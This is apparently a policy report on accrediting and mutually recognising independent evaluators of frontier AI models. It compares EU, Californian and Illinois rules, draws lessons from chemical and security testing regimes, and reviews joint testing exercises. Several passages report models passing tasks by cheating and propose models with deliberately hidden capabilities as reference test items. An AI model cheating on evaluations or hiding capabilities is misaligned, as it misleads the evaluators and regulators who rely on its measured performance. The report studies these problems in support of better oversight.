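The evaluator would have a good case for qualifying under the EU code. Its accreditation would document its staff's skills, its procedures and its handling of confidential information, though the AI Office could give this whatever weight it liked. In California, it could submit the same evidence when applying for IVO status. Illinois is harder because its law requires someone who can audit a company's compliance, and accreditation for a cyber test does little to show that ability. An accredited certifier such as BSI would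 be a more natural choice there, provided it had experience of hiring experts on frontier models.

The texts therefore use similar words for two kinds of work. The EU code is about testing models, while the Illinois act and AB 1405 are about auditing the companies that make them. SB 813 is meant to cover both but is not quite consistent. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires, but it also says that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. METR and other organisations that mainly test what models can do would have to rely on that last clause.

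One organisation could do both the testing and the auditing of management systems if it were accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 for the first and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for the second. Two organisations could also divide the work. The auditor would then check whether the developer had used a competent evaluator, which would be much easier if an accreditation body had already examined the evaluator.

The risks covered overlap more closely. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The EU code also covers these weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation. An evaluator with a separate scope for each risk could use most of them in both places, though Illinois defines cyber risk more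 narrowly, as attacks without meaningful human oversight.

An evaluator can meet several of the rules at once by following the strictest version. It can charge a fixed fee, own no shares in developers and keep staff who recently worked for a developer off that developer's audits. Its report can list the methods, the people involved, their conflicts of interest and any gaps in access, which would cover the main contents required by both AB 1405 and the Illinois act. It is less certain whether the developer may pay for the audit. California and Illinois expressly allow this, but under the EU code it depends on how the AI Office scores financial independence.

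### Where the definitions conflict

Even a careful evaluator may be unable to meet the most restrictive rule, which requires the Commission's experts to be independent of every AI provider. Frontier evaluators commonly work for several developers because there are so few customers. If the Commission reads the rule strictly, it will have to appoint academics or government specialists, and the organisations with the most practice in testing frontier models may be ineligible. Requiring independence only from the company under assessment would keep those organisations available, but it would ignore an evaluator's interest in pleasing the rest of the industry.

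The rules on records also conflict. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years, and SB 813 makes poor documentation a ground for losing IVO status. The Senate's version of the Illinois act allows a developer to make auditors work on its premises and to restrict them from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing materials. An auditor who accepted the strictest of these restrictions in Illinois would not have the records that California expects. Having the developer store the evidence under seal might solve this, but the auditor would then depend on the developer for proof of its own work. An assessor checking the auditor's accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 would also find records missing, and the standard relies heavily on records.

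AB 1405 asks auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency they find, and the Illinois report must include any recommendations for improvement. These provisions also conflict with ISO/IEC 17021-1's ban on recommending specific solutions. A certifier could avoid the conflict by making only general remarks, or by deciding that specific advice is not "appropriate", but a developer would then get less useful advice than from an auditor without accreditation. In California, detailed advice could also disqualify an auditor from checking the fix the next year, because an auditor may not evaluate a control that it materially designed.

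### Where the definitions are empty

The texts are weakest on competence, which matters most for recognition. They require "adequately qualified" evaluators, "sufficient technical expertise" and "demonstrated competence", but leave others to decide what meets those standards. None requires an evaluator to take part in proficiency testing or to show that it can measure a model whose capabilities are already known. ISO/IEC 42006 at least specifies years of experience and hours of training for certifiers' auditors. The AI Office's scoring system may eventually do something similar for evaluators.

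Legislators have mostly left it to standards bodies to define evaluator competence. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few exist for much of frontier testing. SB 813 requires the agency to consider the standards of national and international organisations and of AI developers, and the working groups that advise it must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. An official who wants to know whether a foreign evaluator is competent can check both the laws and the standards they refer to without finding a test to apply.

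California and the AI Office could both recognize accreditation under the international arrangement without new legislation. The agency in California could adopt a criterion like the CPSC's, letting IVOs prove technical expertise by, among other ways, holding accreditation from a body that has signed the arrangement for a named scope. The AI Office could give credit for the same accreditation in its scores, and Article 39 would not prevent this because it governs only notified bodies. Both would need a suitable scope to name and would need to trust that accreditors in other countries apply it equally strictly.

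## The record of existing recognition arrangements

California or the AI Office could rely on accreditation granted abroad only if foreign accreditation bodies were about as strict as domestic ones. Accreditation bodies have spent 25 years trying to assure one another of this. Governments have set up their own recognition arrangements for computer security, chemical safety and chemical weapons, each with a different way of checking competence. Some have worked well, but members of one had to reduce what they accept from each other.

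### One arrangement instead of two

ILAC says its arrangement took effect on 31 January 2001. OECD's *ILAC Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)* counted 104 signatories in August 2021, and ILAC counted 116 in November 2024. According to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF)'s *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), Global ACI's arrangement now covers the laboratories and certifiers that ILAC and IAF used to handle separately, and six regional bodies still support the evaluations.

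Global ACI's *Newsletter* gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a new common mark. Global ACI expects to honour the old marks on certificates and reports until at least January 2029. A government drafting a rule on AI evaluators now should name Global ACI's arrangement but accept reports that still carry an older mark.

Peers evaluate the regional bodies as well as the accreditation bodies. According to *IAF ILAC recognition*, from the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), peers evaluate EA, Europe's regional body, every four years to confirm that it admits and examines its members properly.

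### How peers examine an accreditation body

IAF/ILAC (2025) set out the procedure for an accreditation body that wants its foreign counterparts to recognise its accreditation of testing laboratories. The body must first have handled at least one application from a laboratory, whatever the outcome. It then writes a self-assessment and sends its documents to the evaluation team at least three months before the team's visit.

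The regional body picks the team from a register of trained evaluators, with roughly one member for each accreditation standard. Members must not have worked for or advised the accreditation body in the past three years. When the accreditation body is re-evaluated, most of the team must be new to it.

The visit should preferably fit into one week. The team reads files, interviews staff, and checks whether the accreditation body sent assessors whose expertise matched each laboratory's scope. Some members also observe the body's laboratory assessments. The team presents its findings at the closing meeting. For each finding, the body has to identify the cause, work out how far the problem extends, and supply evidence of its corrections.

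A separate group then reviews the team's report, and a decision-making group votes without the evaluators or anyone from the body concerned. It can approve the body, approve it with conditions such as an earlier re-evaluation, or postpone approval until it sees more evidence. The process should take no more than six months from the first activity. The next full evaluation follows within four years.

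Peer evaluation is a serious check on an accreditation body, but it might reveal little about how that body handles AI. IAF/ILAC organise the observed assessments by standard, and ISO/IEC 17025 covers every kind of testing. An observed assessment must cover all of the standard's requirements but only some of the technical fields. The accreditation body also supplies the list of assessments from which the peer evaluation team chooses. If the body has accredited 500 laboratories and only one tests AI models, the team might observe the assessment of a food laboratory and never see the AI one. Accreditation bodies abroad would then recognise the AI evaluator's accreditation largely on the basis of how the body assessed the food laboratory.

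The rules allow ways around this. A regional body may add requirements for narrower fields within a standard, so it could insist that peers always watch an assessment of an AI evaluator. When it extends recognition to a new area, it may also put a technical expert on the team, supervised by an experienced evaluator. A virologist who knows AI testing could then take part without years of experience in accreditation. But the rule on experts applies to recently added scopes, and testing is an old one, so the regional body would have to decide to treat AI evaluation as new.

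EA's experience with biobanks (collections of biological samples) gives an idea of how long a recognition agreement for AI testing might take. The international standard for biobanks dates from 2018, and EA has had trained evaluators since 2023. According to EA (2026), the biobanking agreement had still not started at the end of 2025 because two members had to pass an evaluation first, though at least nine were willing to try. AI testing already has a general standard, but its evaluators would still need training.

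EA has set up a working group to find a common approach to accrediting organisations that use AI or assess AI systems. Its co-conveners come from the Turkish and Israeli accreditation bodies, according to EA's *Highlights of the 59th General Assembly*. EA members must now use ISO/IEC 42006 when they accredit certifiers of AI management systems. In 2025, EA published new guidance for laboratories on pesticide residues and genetic sequencing, but none on evaluating AI models.

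### What signatories owe each other

Each signatory must treat other signatories' accreditations as equivalent to its own. ILAC (2022) also requires it to encourage users in its own economy to accept reports from foreign laboratories, investigate other signatories' complaints about laboratories it has accredited, and lend staff for peer evaluations. Under a similar arrangement for AI evaluators, if a government in country B received a poor evaluation from an evaluator accredited in country A, B's accreditation body could demand that A's investigate.

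None of this binds governments, and ILAC warns exporters that foreign regulators may still refuse their results. Within the European Economic Area, however, Article 11 of Regulation 765/2008 requires national authorities to accept reports from laboratories accredited by another member state's accreditation body, provided that body has passed EA's peer evaluation (EA, 2025). A German ministry that required accredited AI evaluations could not reject a report merely because a Polish body had accredited the evaluator. Article 11 covers national authorities, so it probably would not bind the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

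British evaluators would not benefit from Article 11 either. UKAS is still a signatory to EA's agreement, so its European counterparts treat its accreditations as equivalent to theirs. But the United Kingdom is outside the European Economic Area, so a German ministry could turn down a report from a UKAS-accredited evaluator that it would have to accept from a Polish one. This matters because many specialist evaluators are British.

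### When an accreditation body fails

The decision-making group can suspend a body for up to six months or withdraw its recognition, either altogether or for particular kinds of accreditation. A suspended body can appeal. It must tell the laboratories it accredits and continue to supervise them, and it may lose the right to use the arrangement's mark.

EA's most recent suspension was of San Marino's accreditation body, which it suspended in June 2025 until September because the body no longer met the conditions of membership, according to EA (2025). In November EA ended the membership. The reason was an unpaid membership fee, so the case shows that EA enforces its rules but not that peer evaluation catches incompetent accreditors.

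Regional suspensions have also led to global ones, as they should. ILAC's *Signatory Status of NAAU, Ukraine Suspended* records that ILAC suspended Ukraine's accreditation body in March 2021, after EA had done so, but only for the accreditation of inspection bodies. In 2023 ILAC likewise followed two other regional bodies in suspending AERSSC of Nepal and OGA of Guatemala, according to ILAC's *Signatory status of AERSSC, Nepal suspended* and *Signatory status of OGA Guatemala suspended*. None of the three notices explains what the suspended body had done wrong.

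European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) scheduled 17 peer evaluations for 2025, including extraordinary evaluations of the Italian and Croatian bodies, but did not publish its reasons for those two. Peer evaluation reports are confidential, and a regulator can see one only if the accreditation body asks for its release and the regional body's management committee agrees. An official in one country would therefore know that another country's accreditation body had passed, but not whether the evaluators had doubts about its work on AI. Governments that want to rely on AI accreditation could make access to the full reports a condition.

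The best evidence of the system's effects comes from trade. Blind, Mangelsdorf and Wilson (2013), in *Mutual Recognition of Accreditation*, studied the food, drink and tobacco industries from 2000 to 2008 using gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from factors such as size and distance. They found that countries in the recognition agreement for quality management certificates traded more with each other than countries outside it, and that membership helped most with access to high-income markets. Countries that already trade a lot may be more likely to join, which would exaggerate the estimated effect. Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch (2018), in *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade*, used a method that accounts for lasting differences between pairs of countries, such as a shared border. They argue that the value of a certificate depends on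 how much buyers trust the accreditation system behind it.

Both studies cover management-system certificates rather than test reports. They can show that buyers trusted foreign certificates, but not that the certifiers deserved that trust.

### Common Criteria and the retreat of 2014

Security testing of IT products resembles AI evaluation more closely than lead testing does, because the tester looks for weaknesses that a clever attacker might find. The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are the shared rules for such tests. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first recognition arrangement in 1998, and more than 30 countries now belong. Some members issue certificates, and the others only accept them. The United Kingdom switched from issuing certificates to only accepting them in 2019.

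A company that wants a certificate for a product such as a firewall hires a licensed laboratory, which normally holds ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. A national certification body, often part of a government security agency, licenses the laboratory, supervises the evaluation and issues the certificate. Before a new country may issue certificates, experts from other members observe its certification body handling real cases, and members later assess one another periodically. Governments therefore recognise certificates backed by another government's agency, which is a stronger guarantee than accreditation alone.

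In 2014 the members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement narrowed the range of security certificates they accept from one another. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, and higher levels require more thorough evaluation. Members had accepted certificates up to EAL4. Under the 2014 text, they accept them only up to EAL2 unless the evaluation follows a "collaborative protection profile", a document written jointly by governments, companies and laboratories that sets out the requirements and tests for one type of product.

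The main reason was that evaluations at higher levels were difficult to compare. They rely more on the evaluator's judgement about where a product might be weak, and it was difficult to tell whether laboratories in different countries had searched equally thoroughly. The United States had already begun to require product-specific profiles with repeatable tests. A general level could also mislead buyers about what a certificate covered. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against a profile that assumed cooperative users in a well-managed environment, an assumption that did not hold for systems exposed to attackers on the internet.

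A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise higher levels under a separate agreement, in particular for smart cards and similar devices. Their laboratories had worked together for years on a common list of attacks and a common method for scoring their difficulty. They could trust one another further because they had written down much more of how evaluators do their work.

Despite that trust, evaluators missed a serious flaw in chips certified at high Common Criteria levels. In 2017 researchers, mainly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, disclosed the flaw, known as ROCA, in a cryptographic library that the chip maker Infineon had supplied for years. It let an attacker work out some secret keys from public ones. Estonia had to block the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards until their holders updated them. The laboratories may well have followed every agreed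 procedure and still missed the flaw, because the procedures did not lead anyone to it.

The arrangement also lets a country reject a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national law or if the product will protect classified information. Members therefore kept the right to decide for themselves about the uses they cared about most. States that want to keep their AI test material secret would probably demand a similar exception.

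There is little evidence on whether the evaluations improved security. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the American programme lacked performance measures and had difficulty documenting its effectiveness.

An accreditation for "evaluation of cyber capability" would be like EAL4, a broad label whose meaning depends on how hard the evaluator tried. The hypothetical scope given earlier for the cyber team, which fixes the tasks, attempts and budget, is closer to a protection profile. Governments that learn from 2014 would start with narrow scopes like this one and widen them once several evaluators had shown that their methods agree.

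### Chemical safety data that members must accept

The OECD's system of Mutual Acceptance of Data dates from 1981. Regulators usually want safety studies, such as animal toxicity tests, before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical. If a laboratory does a study by the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, other member countries must accept the data. Governments are legally bound by this rule, but not by the accreditation or Common Criteria arrangements. Each government still decides what action the data justify, such as a ban. All OECD members take part, as do several other countries, including India, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa.

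Fraud was an important reason for the good laboratory practice rules. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contractor that tested chemicals and drugs, had invented or falsified results. The rules require laboratories to have a study plan, name a director responsible for the whole study, archive raw data and have an independent quality assurance unit check the work.

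Each country has a monitoring authority that inspects its laboratories and audits individual studies. Teams from other countries evaluate these authorities about every ten years, a much lighter peer check than accreditation bodies face. The lighter check works partly because about 150 test guidelines fix the species, doses, number of animals and measurements in advance, so an inspector can compare the records with a published method.

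The OECD estimated in *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) that its chemicals programme saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year, mostly by avoiding repeated tests. The OECD runs the programme itself, and its estimate depends on assumptions about how many tests countries would otherwise repeat. But large savings are plausible, because a single long-term animal study can be very expensive.

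Critics object that good laboratory practice rules favour well-documented studies over informative ones. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) argued that regulators of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, had relied on industry studies that followed the rules but used insensitive methods, and had set aside academic studies that found effects at low doses. An AI evaluator that kept perfect logs but prompted models poorly would present the same problem. The OECD reduces this problem by validating test guidelines before adopting them, but AI evaluation has no comparable process yet.

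### Laboratories that must keep passing tests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. Its inspectors may collect soil, water or blood after a suspected attack, and the results can be evidence that a government committed a war crime. The OPCW sends these samples only to laboratories it has designated, roughly two dozen for environmental samples and a similar group for biomedical ones.

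To be designated by the OPCW, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and at least two A grades and one B in three consecutive proficiency tests, which the OPCW usually runs twice a year. One laboratory prepares the samples and another helps evaluate the results. Participants are not told what the samples contain. They have about two weeks to report the relevant chemicals they find, with adequate evidence for each identification. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that is not there fails the test. Once designated, a laboratory must take part every year, and it can be suspended or lose its status after poor results.

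Repeating the test makes it much harder for a weak laboratory to pass by luck. For simplicity, suppose a laboratory needs a good result in each of three tests. One that succeeds nine times out of ten has about a 73% chance of designation (0.9³), whereas one that succeeds half the time has a 12.5% chance (0.5³). Repetition also makes a good laboratory more likely to fail.

The OPCW also sends each sample to at least two laboratories, usually with control samples that they cannot tell apart from the real ones. This helps explain how the system works among states that deeply distrust one another.

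Rivalry between governments still affects how they receive the results. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW's director-general explained that the OPCW had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample as a standard check on the laboratory's work. The OPCW could account for the result because it knew what the sample contained.

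### Which conditions AI evaluation meets

These arrangements seem to depend on stable methods, reference items, a large pool of laboratories and limited rivalry between participants, though none fully has all four.

| Condition | Laboratory accreditation | Common Criteria | OECD chemical data | OPCW laboratories | Frontier AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable written methods | In most fields | For products with a shared profile | Yes | Agreed rules for identifying chemicals | Only for simple automated tests |
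| Reference items with known answers | In many fields | Few | In some tests | Yes, and central to the system | Hardly any |
| Many laboratories | More than 114,600 | Dozens | Many | About two dozen | A few dozen organisations, not all comparable |
| Limited rivalry | Mostly | Among members | Mostly | No | No |

Reference items, which are test samples with known answers, seem to be the most important part of a recognition arrangement. The OPCW's system has few laboratories and bitter rivals among its members, yet its designations are taken seriously because any laboratory's answers can be checked against the correct ones. The Common Criteria had licensed laboratories, government supervision and friendly members, but no easy way to check how well a laboratory could find an unknown flaw, so its members had to limit themselves to tests they could write down.

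Frontier AI evaluators have almost nothing comparable to an OPCW sample. Institutes have run a few joint exercises on the same models, but nobody knew the correct answer beforehand. A model with a deliberately hidden capability might serve as one, provided it behaves enough like an ordinary model that finding the capability is a fair test of skill.

The situation for methods is somewhat better, since evaluators could agree now on a fixed set of questions, a computing budget and a scoring program, and accreditors could check whether a team had followed them. Open-ended red teaming is in a similar position to Common Criteria evaluations above EAL2, and experience with those suggests that governments should not yet recognise it based on accreditation alone. European work on smart cards suggests that they eventually could, if evaluators spend years sharing and scoring their attacks.

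The small number of AI evaluators is less of an obstacle than it appears, since the OPCW manages with about two dozen laboratories. But the OPCW uses two laboratories for each sample, and doing the same for AI would double the forty tests a year in the earlier illustration, with the same few hundred specialists doing all eighty. Governments might reserve second tests for the most capable models or for results close to a legal threshold.

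Accreditation can do least about rivalry between countries. American and Chinese officials disagree about international governance of AI, and developers in both countries compete for the same markets. In the OPCW, 193 states have agreed to a common ban on chemical weapons, which gives even hostile governments a reason to keep the organization's laboratories credible. No comparable agreement exists for AI. Recognition would probably have to start among countries that already cooperate, as the Common Criteria did with five countries.

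## Comparison exercises in which several evaluators test the same model

Recognition makes sense only if two competent evaluators would get much the same results from the same model. Members of the international network of government institutes have tested models together several times since 2024, but they usually divided the work, so only a few of their results can be compared directly across evaluators.

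The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later took the longer name under which it published its best-practice document. The table lists the network's three joint exercises and one that Singapore and South Korea ran by themselves.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths; reading comprehension; questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore; only the US ran the multilingual questions |
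| Second, published February 2025 | Mistral Large; Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks for Mistral Large | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking |
| Third, published July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents; two others for hacking | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office for hacking |
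| Singapore and South Korea, June 2026 | Three agents | 12 everyday tasks that involve sensitive data | Both institutes, in separate environments |

### Three institutes and one model

The pilot came closest to testing the evaluators. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, the maths problems in a benchmark called GSM8K. They expected to learn little about the model from such easy problems and wanted to see how well their procedures agreed. All three asked the model to reason step by step and showed it eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight.

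The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores that three national teams obtained when testing the same model. The United States got 96.4%, Britain 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer and how much they let the model write. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

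Few evaluation reports would mention either setting. An official with only the three reports could have seen that Singapore disagreed with the others, but not why. The test was also among the easiest kinds to score, because each problem has one correct answer.

The teams then deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving their instructions, and got 82.7. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the right answers the model found with how many of its answers were right.)

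Debugging could not close this 9.4-point gap, because nobody had made a mistake. The British and American teams reported margins of error of only 0.4 and 0.3 points, which evidently left out the effect of the prompt. If two accredited evaluators had reported these scores against a legal threshold of 80, one would have put the model above it and the other well below.

The network's answer was to report a range of scores across prompting strategies. Its members have since agreed that evaluators should describe their methods fully enough for others to replicate the results, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They could not agree on how flexible a common report template should be.

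### Later exercises removed the differences

Before the second exercise, the members agreed on the prompts for the hacking tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with saving time and making the results easier to compare. The UK ran all these tests, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This was a sensible way to study the model, but one institute's tests cannot show whether another would have got the same scores.

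The multilingual tests included a small comparison between sites. Singapore tested both models in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see how much the inference environment (the hardware and software that runs a model) affected the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes these reruns, but its key findings do not include how closely the results matched.

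The exercises give useful evidence on grading. A language model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then people from the institutes judged it too. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Often the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the automatic judge had accepted the warning.

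Human graders also disagreed. In one case the model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection. The English grader thought the answer too vague to be useful in practice, but the French grader did not. Differences in national law also caused disagreement. The Canadian team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so asking for the full poem was no longer a useful test of whether a model would help with piracy there. An evaluator in a country where the poem was still protected could fail a model for an answer that a Canadian evaluator would rightly pass.

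Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the model wrote. This is encouraging, but a sizeable minority of the mismatches depended on the grader.

Grading agents proved harder still, because a grader has to judge all of an agent's steps as well as its final answer. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one automatic judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and another on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The human graders also disagreed with each other over questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others readily marked cases as impossible to assess.

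The Canadian and French teams calculated different English pass rates for the same agent, 57.1% and 60% respectively, although Singapore had run the English test only once for each agent. The French team may have left out the cases that graders could not assess.

### Which settings mattered for hacking tests

The hacking part of the third exercise had the best design for comparing sites. The AI Office and the UK and Australian institutes ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They used 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode to test two openly available models, called E and F. They first ran a common baseline to make sure their set-ups were consistent, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words a model reads and writes). Then each institute varied different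 settings.

Most of the changes had little effect. Seah and colleagues found no significant difference from rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools. Agents that lost a tool usually worked around the loss, for example by running the missing program from inside another one. Doubling the token limit solved almost no additional tasks, though the institutes warn that it might help a more capable model.

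Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed little. (The report's closing list of findings names the wrong model for this result.) Model F's score probably changed less because two other settings limited its randomness. An evaluator could therefore report the temperature accurately and still leave out settings that another team would need to reproduce the score.

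The number of attempts also affects an evaluator's overall score. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. A team that counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts would report a much higher score than a team that averages over all the attempts.

Seah and colleagues did not measure how much the choice of institute affected the results. They pooled the runs in a statistical model whose variables include the token limit, tools, instructions and temperature, but not the institute. A laboratory regulator would most want to know the effect of the institute, and the institutes could probably calculate it from the baseline runs they already have.

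Singapore and South Korea went further in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two countries' institutes agreed on 12 scenarios, such as processing a refund, and on the main features of the agents and the grading criteria. Each institute then built its own test environment, to see whether using different environments affected the findings. In the Korean version, the agent had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, whereas in Singapore's the software had the agent and user take turns. None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely.

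This design tests whether different laboratories reach the same conclusion, which is close to what a government that accepts foreign reports needs to know. The conclusion in this case was broad, so laboratories could agree on it despite large differences in their scores.

Baek and colleagues also identified a way for a poor set-up to make an agent look safe. If an agent never manages to send an email, nobody can judge whether it would have included a password, and the safety score leaves that question out. They therefore tracked how often this happened. Two evaluators' safety scores would be hard to compare without the same information.

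The British and American institutes have also tested models together before release. In 2024 they examined OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, a trade press article by Hersey (2024), counts the Anthropic test among the first real signs of collaboration. But NIST describes the work on o1 as "separate but complementary tests". This gave the developer wider coverage, but neither institute repeated the other's tests to check its scores. Evaluators seem to rarely publish replications of one another's frontier tests.

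### One evaluator, several scores

Scores can also vary widely within a single organisation. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length counted in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

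As a simplified example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 40 and passes by cheating in 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 60% if they count as successes. The 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than this length under the first rule, equal to it under the second and longer under the third. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, the three horizons can be far apart.

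METR considered the figures unreliable, and it had already said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Publishing all three figures told readers more than any one could have. But a law that set a limit of 50 hours would also need a rule on cheating, because without one the same evaluator could pass or fail the same model on the same data.

The ARC Prize Foundation had a similar difficulty with harnesses in September 2026. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments that people can solve without special knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with another of the foundation's harnesses, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task.

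The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models. A regulator concerned with what a skilled user could do with a model would have more reason to look at the higher one. The best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows for both purposes. It recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way but allows them to adapt prompts and settings to the aim of the test. A scope of accreditation would also have to state the aim, because two evaluators following this advice with different aims could differ by 37 points.

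### How a proficiency test would score evaluators

Proficiency testing turns such differences into a verdict on each laboratory. Besides the item's agreed value, an organiser working to ISO/IEC 17043 needs an allowed standard deviation, which expresses how much spread between competent laboratories is acceptable. Each laboratory then gets a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − agreed value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

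A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable. Suppose the agreed value is 60, the allowed standard deviation is 5, and a laboratory reports 74. Its z-score is (74 − 60) ÷ 5 = 2.8, which is questionable. A result of 75 would have a z-score of 3 and be unsatisfactory.

A questionable result is a warning that the laboratory should look for a cause. If competent laboratories' results follow a normal distribution with the allowed standard deviation, about one in 22 falls outside the satisfactory range, so a round with 30 good evaluators would produce one or two warnings by chance. Accreditors therefore look for repeated poor results, as the OPCW does with its laboratories.

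Nobody scored the pilot this way, but its SQuAD2.0 results show how much the scores depend on the organiser's two choices. The table gives the z-scores each institute would have received.

| Agreed value | Allowed standard deviation | UK (73.3) | Singapore (77.5) | US (82.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle score, 77.5 | 5 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Middle score, 77.5 | 2 | −2.1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Highest score, 82.7 | 2 | −4.7 | −2.6 | 0 |

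Every evaluator passes under the wider allowance, although their scores are more than nine points apart. Under the narrower allowance, the British and American results are both questionable. If the highest score is used as the agreed value, the British result fails.

The allowed difference between evaluators' scores should depend on what governments need the scores for. If a threshold is 65 and models often score between 60 and 70, a test that lets evaluators differ by ten points is of little use. In an established field, the organiser can also look at how closely good laboratories have agreed in the past. AI evaluators have hardly any record of this kind, and the pilot's figures suggest that a limit strict enough for a regulator would fail some of the most experienced teams unless they used the same prompts.

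Some schemes use another score, Eₙ, which divides the gap between two results by the square root of the sum of their squared reported uncertainties. A score above 1 is unsatisfactory. With the British and American margins as reported, the gap of 9.4 gives an Eₙ of about 19. An evaluator could pass by reporting a much wider margin, which would better reflect the effect of the harness but might make the report too vague for a regulator. Organisers could use both scores, so that evaluators had to be reasonably accurate and realistic about their accuracy.

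### Where the agreed value would come from

In chemistry, the organiser may know the correct value because someone weighed the lead before mixing it into the paint. Otherwise, it can use the result from a reference laboratory with a better method, or the consensus of experts or participants.

Frontier models don't have a known level of hacking ability against which to check evaluators' scores, although researchers can plant known properties in smaller or specially trained models. No reference laboratory has a method that others accept as better. The developer may know the model best, but an independent test is supposed to check the developer's figure. The remaining option is to compare each score with the evaluators' consensus, which in so small a field might be the median of five or six scores.

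The consensus score may understate a model's dangerous capabilities, because weak prompting easily makes scores too low. Scores can also be too high, for example when a model cheats, but reviewers can often detect this in the transcripts. The laboratory that reported 74 in the earlier example may have done the best work in the round. An organiser should examine the transcripts behind the highest score and, if they are sound, raise the agreed value to match it.

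Errors that evaluators share are harder to correct. The Japanese team in the second exercise compared the automatic judge with human graders on 800 responses from the two models. The graders found 111 responses unacceptable, and the judge missed 59 of those. If several evaluators had relied on that judge without human checks, they might have agreed closely with one another and still overlooked about half of the unacceptable responses.

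The hacking tests had a similar problem. Both models failed one Intercode task on all ten attempts. The institutes found that the agent had tried to download a file but the test machine could not find the website, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Any evaluator that used the same test machine would probably have recorded the same failures. Seah and colleagues found signs of such environment faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Their keyword search may have flagged some faults that made no difference, and a more capable model might have worked around others.

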